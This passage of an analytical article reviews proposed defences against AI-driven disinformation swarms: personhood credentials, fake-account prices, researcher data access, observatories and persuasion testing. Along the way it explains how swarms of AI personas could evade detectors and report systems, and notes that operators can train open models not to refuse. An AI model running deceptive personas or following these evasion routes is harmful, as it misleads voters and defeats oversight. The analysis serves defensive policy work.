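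Schroeder and colleagues also suggest pooling anonymous feedback from shields into a public early-warning system. They admit that a swarm could abuse it by approving its own posts and falsely reporting opponents. In La Gatta and colleagues' experiment, 47% of the accounts reported once were bots, and six of the seven accounts reported four times were bots. Repeated reports were informative in that experiment because they all came from human participants. In the tram campaign, the consultant's forty personas could each report the same real supporter of the tram.

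Giving more weight to people whose past reports were accurate would make this harder. In the experiment, this weighting raised the share of correct flags from 58% to 67%. But the personas could earn a good record by reporting ordinary spam for a few months, then start reporting the tram's supporters.

### Practising against simulated swarms

Marcus and colleagues compare the proposed tests on artificial social networks to a fire drill, because the tests would show which defences fail before a real attack. Schroeder and colleagues think simulation may be the only reliable way to study how swarms behave, because defenders can't see how an attacker's agents make decisions.

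Antonakaki and Ioannidis found a serious weakness in this plan. They had AI agents imitate 100 real Telegram channels and put fake channels among them. The detector that compared meaning had perfectly identified the same kind of campaign in real data, but its AUC fell to about 0.6 in the simulation. To catch 80% of the fakes, it had to flag more than half of the honest channels.

The honest agents were too alike because they all ran on one model and reacted to the same news. By the detector's measure, a typical simulated channel was about 40 times more similar to the others than a real one was. The fakes also published more ordinary posts in the simulation, which explains part of the drop. Olejnik and colleagues' simulator, IO Factory, might have the same problem because language models also play its audience.

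Simulated swarms are still useful for testing detectors if researchers mix them with real posts. But Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that campaigns would be harder to find if real conversations became more uniform, which could happen as more people use AI to write their own posts.

### What data can researchers get?

Independent researchers looking for a swarm need a lot of data, including who posted what and when, and which accounts the platform later removed. Twitter, now X, ended free research access in 2023, and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A British taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers, according to Gardener (2026), *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*.

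The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal right to data from platforms that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists Meta, X and TikTok among the companies covered, and Reddit and ChatGPT joined them in August 2026. A platform that breaks the law can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Qualified researchers can get platform data that is already public, and vetted researchers can request internal data, which might include the signals that best reveal a swarm, such as shared devices. The EU published the detailed rules for requesting internal data only in July 2025, and officials were still meeting platforms in May 2026 to help launch the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

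Both routes are for studying risks within the EU. Platforms can't reject researchers because of where they are based, as Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* explains, so an American could apply. But a researcher studying only the 2028 US election would probably have no right to the data.

X's case shows how slowly the law can work. The Commission fined it €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. X had set narrow eligibility rules and banned researchers from scraping (collecting posts automatically from its pages), while selling access for $5,000 a month. In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to provide free access, process applications faster and remove the contractual ban on scraping for eligible researchers. X has six months to carry out the plan, so the changes may not be complete until January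 2027. The board of national regulators advising the Commission considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026).

Meta and TikTok offer tools for researchers, but Bekavac and Palmieri found large gaps in them. They used test accounts to record what Instagram and TikTok showed users around the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, then searched for the same posts through the official tools. Meta's tool left out 49% of the Instagram posts because the accounts behind them had too few followers. A swarm of fake residents with thirty followers each could fall entirely below that limit. Meta also allows only 1,000 queries a week, which a researcher could use up collecting the comments on a few popular posts.

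TikTok's tool provides 32 of the 186 pieces of information that the platform sends to a user's browser. The missing ones include labels for AI-made content and signs that TikTok has limited a post's reach. Between 18% and 23% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules. The rate was about twice as high for political posts. If TikTok removed a swarm, researchers looking for it a month later might find little to study.

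Bekavac and Palmieri could measure these gaps only because they had collected the posts independently. Under its new terms, X will no longer forbid eligible researchers to do the same, but it hasn't promised to stop blocking their software.

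## Would the paper's other countermeasures work?

Most of the paper's other proposals would make a swarm more expensive to run, but few would stop an operator with a government's budget. Schroeder and colleagues accept this and don't claim that anyone can prevent every attack. By December 2026, most of the proposals existed only in part or not at all.

### Proving that a person is behind an account

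A personhood credential lets a user prove that she is a real person without revealing which one. Marcus and colleagues call this "verified-yet-anonymous" and compare it to a digital stamp. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, describes a version for the EU's digital identity wallets, which are phone apps that hold government-issued identity data. Suppose a real baker in the tram town wants to use one to join an online group:

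1. The baker's phone shows her identity data to an issuer, an organisation that checks whether the data is valid.
2. The phone picks a random number, disguises it and sends the disguised number to the issuer.
3. The issuer signs the disguised number. It does this only a fixed number of times per person in each period.
4. The phone removes the disguise. It now has a valid signature on the original number, which the issuer has never seen.
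5. The phone sends the number and the signature to the group's website, which checks them with the issuer's public key.

The signature shows the website that the issuer vouched for someone, but not who. The issuer couldn't recognise the signature even if the website shared it. However, the issuer and the website could together guess the baker's identity if the baker visited the website seconds after contacting the issuer.

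A toy example shows how someone can sign a number without seeing it. The issuer publishes the numbers 3 and 33 and keeps the number 7 secret. After each multiplication, everyone keeps only the remainder from dividing by 33. The baker's number is 9. Her phone picks 2 as the disguise and multiplies 9 by 2³ to get 72, which leaves 6. The issuer raises 6 to the power of 7, which leaves 30. The phone divides 30 by 2 to remove the disguise, so the signature is 15. The website checks the signature by calculating 15³ to get 3,375, which leaves 9, the baker's number. The issuer saw only 6 and 30. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so nobody can work out the secret one.

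The limit in step 3 would constrain a swarm's operator. In Porcelli's design, the most identities one person can have on a website is the sum of the limits of all the issuers it accepts. If the website accepts three issuers and each signs two numbers per person, one person can have up to six identities. The tram consultant would then need the credentials of at least seven people to run her forty personas. If the website accepted only one issuer with a limit of one, she would need the credentials of forty people.

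The limit doesn't work yet. EU law requires every member state to offer a wallet by December 2026, but Porcelli points out that the current design lets a user replace the pseudonym an issuer knows her by and get more signatures. World, a private system that scans irises, has verified about 18 million people by its own count, roughly 0.2% of the world's population.

People can also sell access to their credentials. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that such systems keep their guarantees only if people can't resell or share credentials and AI agents can't generate them. Idena, an earlier system, tested whether its members were human, and some rented out their keys to people who controlled many keys at once. Renting would still cost an operator more than buying fake accounts does now, because the credentials expire. If people charged $5 a month, 10,000 personas would cost $600,000 a year.

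An operator with real supporters might not need to rent anything. Kunst and colleagues cite reporting on LogiVote, a commercial platform that writes a different comment for each supporter to post and has had clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Those supporters would all pass a check that they are human. Porcelli's design even lets a person authorise a program to use her credential, so it proves that someone vouches for an account but not that she wrote its posts. Kunst and colleagues therefore propose treating companies that coordinate such campaigns as political action committees, which in the United States must disclose their donors and spending.

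Schroeder and colleagues call proof of human "no panacea" for other reasons. Millions of people online have no identity documents, thieves can take over verified accounts, and biometric checks put privacy at risk. Forcing people to use their real identity can also endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. Schroeder's team therefore proposes letting verified people post anonymously, rechecking accounts from time to time, and perhaps charging a symbolic fee. Rechecking should help against theft, but someone who rents out an account can pass the check again.

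Dissidents may also need protection from the organisation that issues the credential. In Porcelli's design, a state that ran the issuer or obtained its records would know who held credentials, though not which websites they visited. It could also cancel someone's identity data and stop her from getting more. In their October paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues want proof of human to be optional, with strong legal protection against unmasking. They cite research on Egypt, where opponents of the regime used accounts without personal information to avoid retaliation. A law against unmasking would do little to protect them if the government that wrote it was also trying to identify them.

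The paper proposes encouraging the use of such credentials, whereas Marcus and colleagues' essay proposes requiring them for "high-reach interactions". They argue that this would make it "financially ruinous" for one operator to secretly run ten thousand accounts. They don't define high reach. If they mean posts that many people see, the rule would miss the tram campaign, because each invented resident has only a few readers and the deception depends on the number of invented residents. A platform could avoid this problem by letting anyone post but counting only verified users' likes when deciding what to promote. Anonymous dissidents could still post, and their posts could spread if verified users liked them.

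### What do fake accounts cost?

Buying the accounts for a swarm is cheap. Most platforms text a code to each new user's phone number, on the assumption that a person will read it. Vendors use SIM farms, collections of thousands of SIM cards, to receive these codes automatically, and they sell the verifications in bulk. One SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms.

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks these prices. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives averages for the year to July 2025, from a study published in *Science* in December 2025. Two of the swarm article's authors, Sander van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko, help run the index.

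| Country of the phone number | Average price per verification | Cost of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $49,300 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $32,400 |
| United States | $0.26 | $2,600 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $800 |

When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% with another. If an operator also had to pay for failed attempts, 10,000 US accounts would cost about $12,400 at the lower success rate and less than $2,900 at the higher one. Many attempts fail because they use virtual phone numbers, which platforms have learned to block. An operator also has to keep the accounts from being suspended, which is why the Chinese company GoLaxy assigned a separate person and device to each cluster.

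Likes and comments are cheap too. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, which cites a NATO-affiliated research centre, €10 buys about 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. An operator could therefore use AI personas to hold conversations and buy views, likes and comments separately.

The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices of fake accounts in Japan and Australia to SIM card costs and photo ID rules. This suggests that regulation can raise prices, but it may not protect the country that adopts it. A Facebook account registered with a Russian number can post about Japanese politics, and most users won't notice. But WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so an operator who wants to look local has to buy local ones. In the month before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, while the researchers found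 no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram.

Vendors adapted when Russia banned third parties from registering accounts. By September 2025 they had stopped selling verifications with Russian numbers, but those based in Russia went on selling foreign ones. The University of Cambridge describes Britain as the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, in April 2025. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has written rules for mobile operators that will take effect alongside the ban. The Cambridge index could show whether British prices then rise and whether vendors sell more numbers from other countries instead.

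Raising the price per account would hinder large swarms most. For the tram consultant's forty personas, British phone numbers would cost $4 and Japanese ones about $197, a minor expense for her either way. In *How AI Swarms Weaponize Disinformation*, CXOTalk's interview with Schroeder and Kunst, Schroeder said that a swarm might not need millions of agents and that a few very convincing ones could be enough. If he is right, higher account prices would have the least effect on some of the swarms that worry him most.

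### Cutting the profits

Some platforms share advertising revenue with people whose posts attract attention. Kunst told CXOTalk that these platforms in effect pay malicious actors to pollute them. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want platforms to pay nothing for content that malicious swarms spread, and to discount fake engagement when they rank posts and share revenue.

Losing this income would hurt some operators much more than others. Alliance4Europe's *Making the National Centre for Information Defence (NCID) work* (2026) describes at least 29 coordinated YouTube channels that used an AI tool to publish more than 7,300 videos in ten months. If those channels depend on advertising, a ban on revenue could close them. Alliance4Europe also found a network of fake X accounts, run mainly from Benin and Nigeria, in Dutch, Hungarian and Swedish elections. The ban would do little to that network,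 which is for hire, or to the tram consultant, whose money comes from a client.

A ban could still affect state campaigns indirectly. Many accounts in Doppelganger, a Russian operation, showed traces of earlier cryptocurrency promotion, so the operators had probably bought them. If spam paid less, governments might find fewer used accounts to buy.

A ban on revenue also requires someone to decide which content a swarm spread. If a real shopkeeper makes a popular video about the parking story without knowing that an invented baker started it, taking her income from the video would punish her for being deceived.

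Detection mistakes do less harm when a platform discounts fake engagement. Suppose a post has 50 likes from real people and 400 from a swarm, while a rival post has 100 real likes. The platform ignores likes from accounts its detector flags, which include 80% of the swarm and 2% of real people. The first post's count falls from 450 to 129 and the rival's from 100 to 98. The swarm's post still wins, but by 31 likes instead of 350. The wrongly flagged users lose a little influence over the ranking but can still post.

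The paper also proposes that platforms publish audited figures for bot traffic. These would be useful to advertisers, who pay to reach people. Porcelli notes that Meta already makes similar estimates, putting duplicate accounts at roughly 10% of its monthly active users and false accounts at roughly 4%. But a company's own count depends on how well it detects fakes, so a platform with a poor detector could report very few bots even if it had many. An auditor would do better to investigate a random sample of accounts independently.

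### Removing platforms from app stores

Schroeder and colleagues would bar platforms that break the rules from app stores or advertising markets. They choose this penalty because they distrust both the market, where platforms can profit from tolerating fakes, and governments, which could punish platforms selectively or write rules that only a large, centralised company could follow. They call government failure a "symmetric" risk, and hope a financial penalty will work better than voluntary promises while leaving less room for political abuse.

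The penalty probably wouldn't do the second of these. Someone still has to decide whether a platform has broken the rules, and an official who would fine a company unfairly could also have its app removed from an app store. If the decision went to the app stores, Apple and Google would gain power over other companies. Google would also have a conflict of interest, since it owns YouTube and sells advertising. The penalty also fits badly with decentralised networks, where many independent servers share one app and an honest server could lose its users because of a careless one.

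TikTok is a partial precedent, though its case concerned ownership rather than bots. In January 2025, Apple and Google removed it from their American app stores because a federal law required its Chinese owner to sell it. They restored it the following month after the Justice Department assured them they wouldn't face penalties, and President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcing the law. The case shows that removal can happen overnight and that a president can decide whether the penalty applies.

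### An observatory for influence operations

The AI Influence Observatory would be a network of universities, non-governmental organisations and international bodies. Its members would agree on standards of evidence, share limited data in ways that protect privacy, and let approved researchers analyse it. They would compare technical signs of coordination with the work of journalists and whistleblowers. An impartial international body would investigate severe cross-border cases and publish reports, which regulators could use as evidence when they impose penalties.

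The observatory's members would decide whether what looked like a group of people was really a swarm, and leave others to decide who was right. Marcus and colleagues insist that it must not become a government-run "Ministry of Truth". In June 2026, SINTEF still described the observatory as an idea that Schroeder supported.

The European Centre for Democratic Resilience, which began work in February 2026, has some of the same aims. It is part of the European Democracy Shield, a set of measures that the European Commission presented in November 2025. The European Commission's *The new European Centre for Democratic Resilience starts its work* (2026) calls the centre a "voluntary strategic hub" where member states can share expertise about foreign manipulation and disinformation. All 27 member states take part, and the centre's objectives include better early warning and faster responses.

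The centre differs from the observatory mainly in its membership. Its members are governments and EU institutions, whereas universities and civil society groups would form much of the observatory. Outside organisations can advise the centre through a separate Stakeholder Platform. The platform began as a pilot in September 2026 with two existing networks, the European Digital Media Observatory and the European Fact-Checking Standards Network, according to The Brussels Times' *EU takes aim at disinformation as new network bridges research and policy* (2026). Other organisations can apply by 17 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *European Centre for Democratic Resilience*. The full platform should start work in spring 2027, as The Brussels Times' *EU unveils new push against disinformation through democratic resilience platform* (2026) reports.

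Government membership gives the centre money and access to officials. But *The European Centre for Democratic Resilience* (2026), by TEPSA, a network of European political research institutes, warns that illiberal governments could co-opt it. A government that runs its own influence operations would have reason to steer the centre towards foreign campaigns instead. The observatory's looser structure makes such a takeover harder, but also leaves nobody clearly responsible for funding the observatory.

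Alliance4Europe raises a different objection, arguing that Europe already detects many operations but is too slow to disrupt them. During Poland's 2025 presidential election, Doppelganger used 279 fake X accounts that posed as Polish voters, and X had suspended only four of them a month after the operation began. France's agency VIGINUM can identify foreign campaigns but can't remove their posts. Platforms also vary widely in how much they remove. In Hungary's April 2026 election, Meta removed 73% of the items reported to it, often within a day, while Google removed none of 15 identical advertisements.

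If platforms ignore reports about crude fake accounts, they might ignore an observatory's reports too. Schroeder and colleagues answer that regulators could act on the evidence, so the observatory depends on regulators who are willing to. Alliance4Europe's evidence is also limited to operations that somebody found. A quiet swarm could go undetected, and then speed wouldn't help. Alliance4Europe has an interest in the outcome as well, since it wants Britain's new centre to work with networks like its own.

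### Answering a swarm with labelled AI

Schroeder and colleagues would also consider using AI agents that openly answer a swarm. In the tram campaign, an agent labelled as the council's could reply to the invented baker with the real parking plans. They call this "perhaps the most perilous countermeasure" because a government could use such agents to suppress dissent or help its own candidates. The council may be the tram's main supporter, in which case its agents would be campaigning in the referendum they claimed to protect.

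The paper would allow such agents only with independent oversight, public criteria for what counts as manipulation, and clear labels on everything the agents post. It also calls for the agents to be few and precise, since flooding a platform with corrections would crowd out posts by people. The paper is less clear about when agents should act. It says they could prepare communities before a campaign takes hold, but also that they should act only where someone has detected and verified manipulation. An agent can't do both unless it prepares people for campaigns that have already appeared elsewhere.

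Some evidence suggests that labelled AI can persuade people. The participants in Costello, Pennycook and Rand's experiment knew they were talking to an AI, and their belief in conspiracy theories still fell. A labelled agent also has an advantage over a hidden persona, which has to write short, slow messages to pass as human. In one of Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' experiments, an AI lost its lead over the best human persuaders when it wrote messages like these. But a labelled agent can only persuade people who are willing to talk to it, and residents who distrust the council might not be.

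Schroeder and colleagues give two reasons why defenders can't just build good swarms to fight the bad ones. Platforms often reward posts that provoke outrage, fear and group loyalty, so manipulators' messages tend to spread further than careful ones. Honest defenders also can't pretend to be other people or exploit emotions and biases, the methods that make malicious swarms effective.

The council is also at a disadvantage because its agents are labelled. A sensible reader would count forty of them as one source, while the consultant's forty personas look like forty different people who agree. To match that effect, the council would have to hide that its agents were connected, and it would then be running a malicious swarm itself.

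Schroeder sounded more open to the idea in the CXOTalk interview. He said good swarms could check facts, and that researchers should study how such swarms would compete with bad ones. Kunst replied that even a well-meant swarm partly normalises using swarms for political goals.

### Warning people in advance

"Prebunking" means teaching people about a manipulation tactic before they encounter it, often with a harmless example. Before the referendum, an electoral commission could show residents how one operator might invent a baker, a bus driver and a worried parent who all claim to have found the same problem. Its advantage is that nobody has to identify a swarm first or remove anyone's posts.

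The effects seem modest. In 2022, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues reported a field test in which they showed short videos about manipulation techniques as YouTube advertisements. People who had seen a video were about 5% better at recognising the technique when tested within a day. Zerback and Töpfl studied comments by fake citizens, which are closer to the problem of swarms. They found that only one kind of warning protected readers, and its effect soon faded.

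Prebunking is hard to apply to swarms because their posts needn't contain an obvious trick. People could learn to ask how many independent sources they are seeing, but that may not be enough. In one of Yousif, Aboody and Keil's experiments, a repeated source stayed persuasive even when participants had just identified it. A campaign that told people to distrust strangers would also make them distrust their real neighbours.

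Schroeder told CXOTalk that corrections often miss the people who believed the false story, and suggested notifying the people a campaign had targeted. Platforms can do this because they know who interacted with an account, and Twitter did it in 2018 for users who had interacted with accounts from Russia's Internet Research Agency. Such a notice names particular accounts, so it should spread less suspicion than a general warning. However, it comes after the conversation and possibly after the vote.

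### Testing how persuasive a model is

Schroeder and colleagues want leading AI laboratories to submit their models to standard persuasion tests. A tester could use the before-and-after method that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used to compare 19 models. Deciding what to do with the score would be harder. Schroeder and colleagues do not say what score should lead a laboratory to hold a model back, and a model may score highly because it explains things well. A useful test would also measure how many of the model's claims are true.

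A swarm's agents need to do more than persuade someone in one conversation. They also have to keep their life stories consistent, avoid suspicion and work together. A more direct test would be to have a model run accounts for forty invented residents on behalf of a hidden client, and record whether it refused and how well it did. Even with such a test, an operator could use an open model on private computers and train it not to refuse.

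AI companies have approached persuasion risks differently. OpenAI published persuasion results for several of its models, but in April 2025 it removed persuasion from the severe risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. It said it would address the problem through its usage rules and by investigating misuse. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework that September. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also commits companies that sign its safety chapter to assess this risk. But if companies design their own tests, their scores may not be comparable, a problem that a standard test would solve.

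OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also publish reports on influence operations they have caught. These reports show what operators did with a model, which a laboratory test can't. But the companies choose which cases to describe and publish after the misuse has happened.

### Would anyone adopt these measures?

Two outside experts doubted that the other countermeasures would work as soon as the *Science* article appeared. Lukasz Olejnik, who later built the IO Factory simulator with three of the article's authors, told WIRED that the political climate might not favour observatories that monitor online discussion. Nina Jankowicz, who heads the American Sunlight Project, saw very little political will to deal with the harms of AI.

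In 2022 Jankowicz led the Disinformation Governance Board, an advisory body in the US Department of Homeland Security. Critics accused the board of censorship, and the department suspended it about three weeks after announcing it, then later closed it. In *The UK Gets Serious About Countering Disinformation*, published in October, Jankowicz (2026) compared that failure with the task facing Britain and asked whether Britain's new centre could survive a similar backlash.

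The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced the National Centre for Information Defence on 22 September to "detect, attribute and disrupt" disinformation from hostile states. He gave few details, according to *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation* (Martin, 2026). Two months later the centre still had no defined remit, Alliance4Europe reported, and people online were already calling it a "Ministry of Truth". Marcus and colleagues had used the same phrase to describe what an observatory must not become.

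Critics have reason to be suspicious. *Burnham's disinformation unit could repeat Covid-era censorship* (Hurfurt, 2026) points out that earlier British units accused newspapers of spreading disinformation and that the military monitored members of parliament. Schroeder and colleagues would avoid some of this by looking for hidden coordination instead of judging whether posts are true. But the unit would still have to watch what people do online, and real protesters also coordinate.

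Independent groups are also under pressure, even in Europe. In October 2026, EU DisinfoLab held a conference on disinformation in Vilnius, with 650 participants and a panel on the United States as a source of foreign manipulation. The US State Department urged EU countries and Canada to withdraw support, and several sponsors removed their logos, according to European Partnership for Democracy's *Civil society calls on the European Parliament to condemn pressures on #Disinfo2026* (2026). The French government and the city's development agency, Go Vilnius, kept their sponsorship. The statement also describes drastic cuts in funding for civil society. With those cuts, an observatory would compete for money with the organisations it needs as members.
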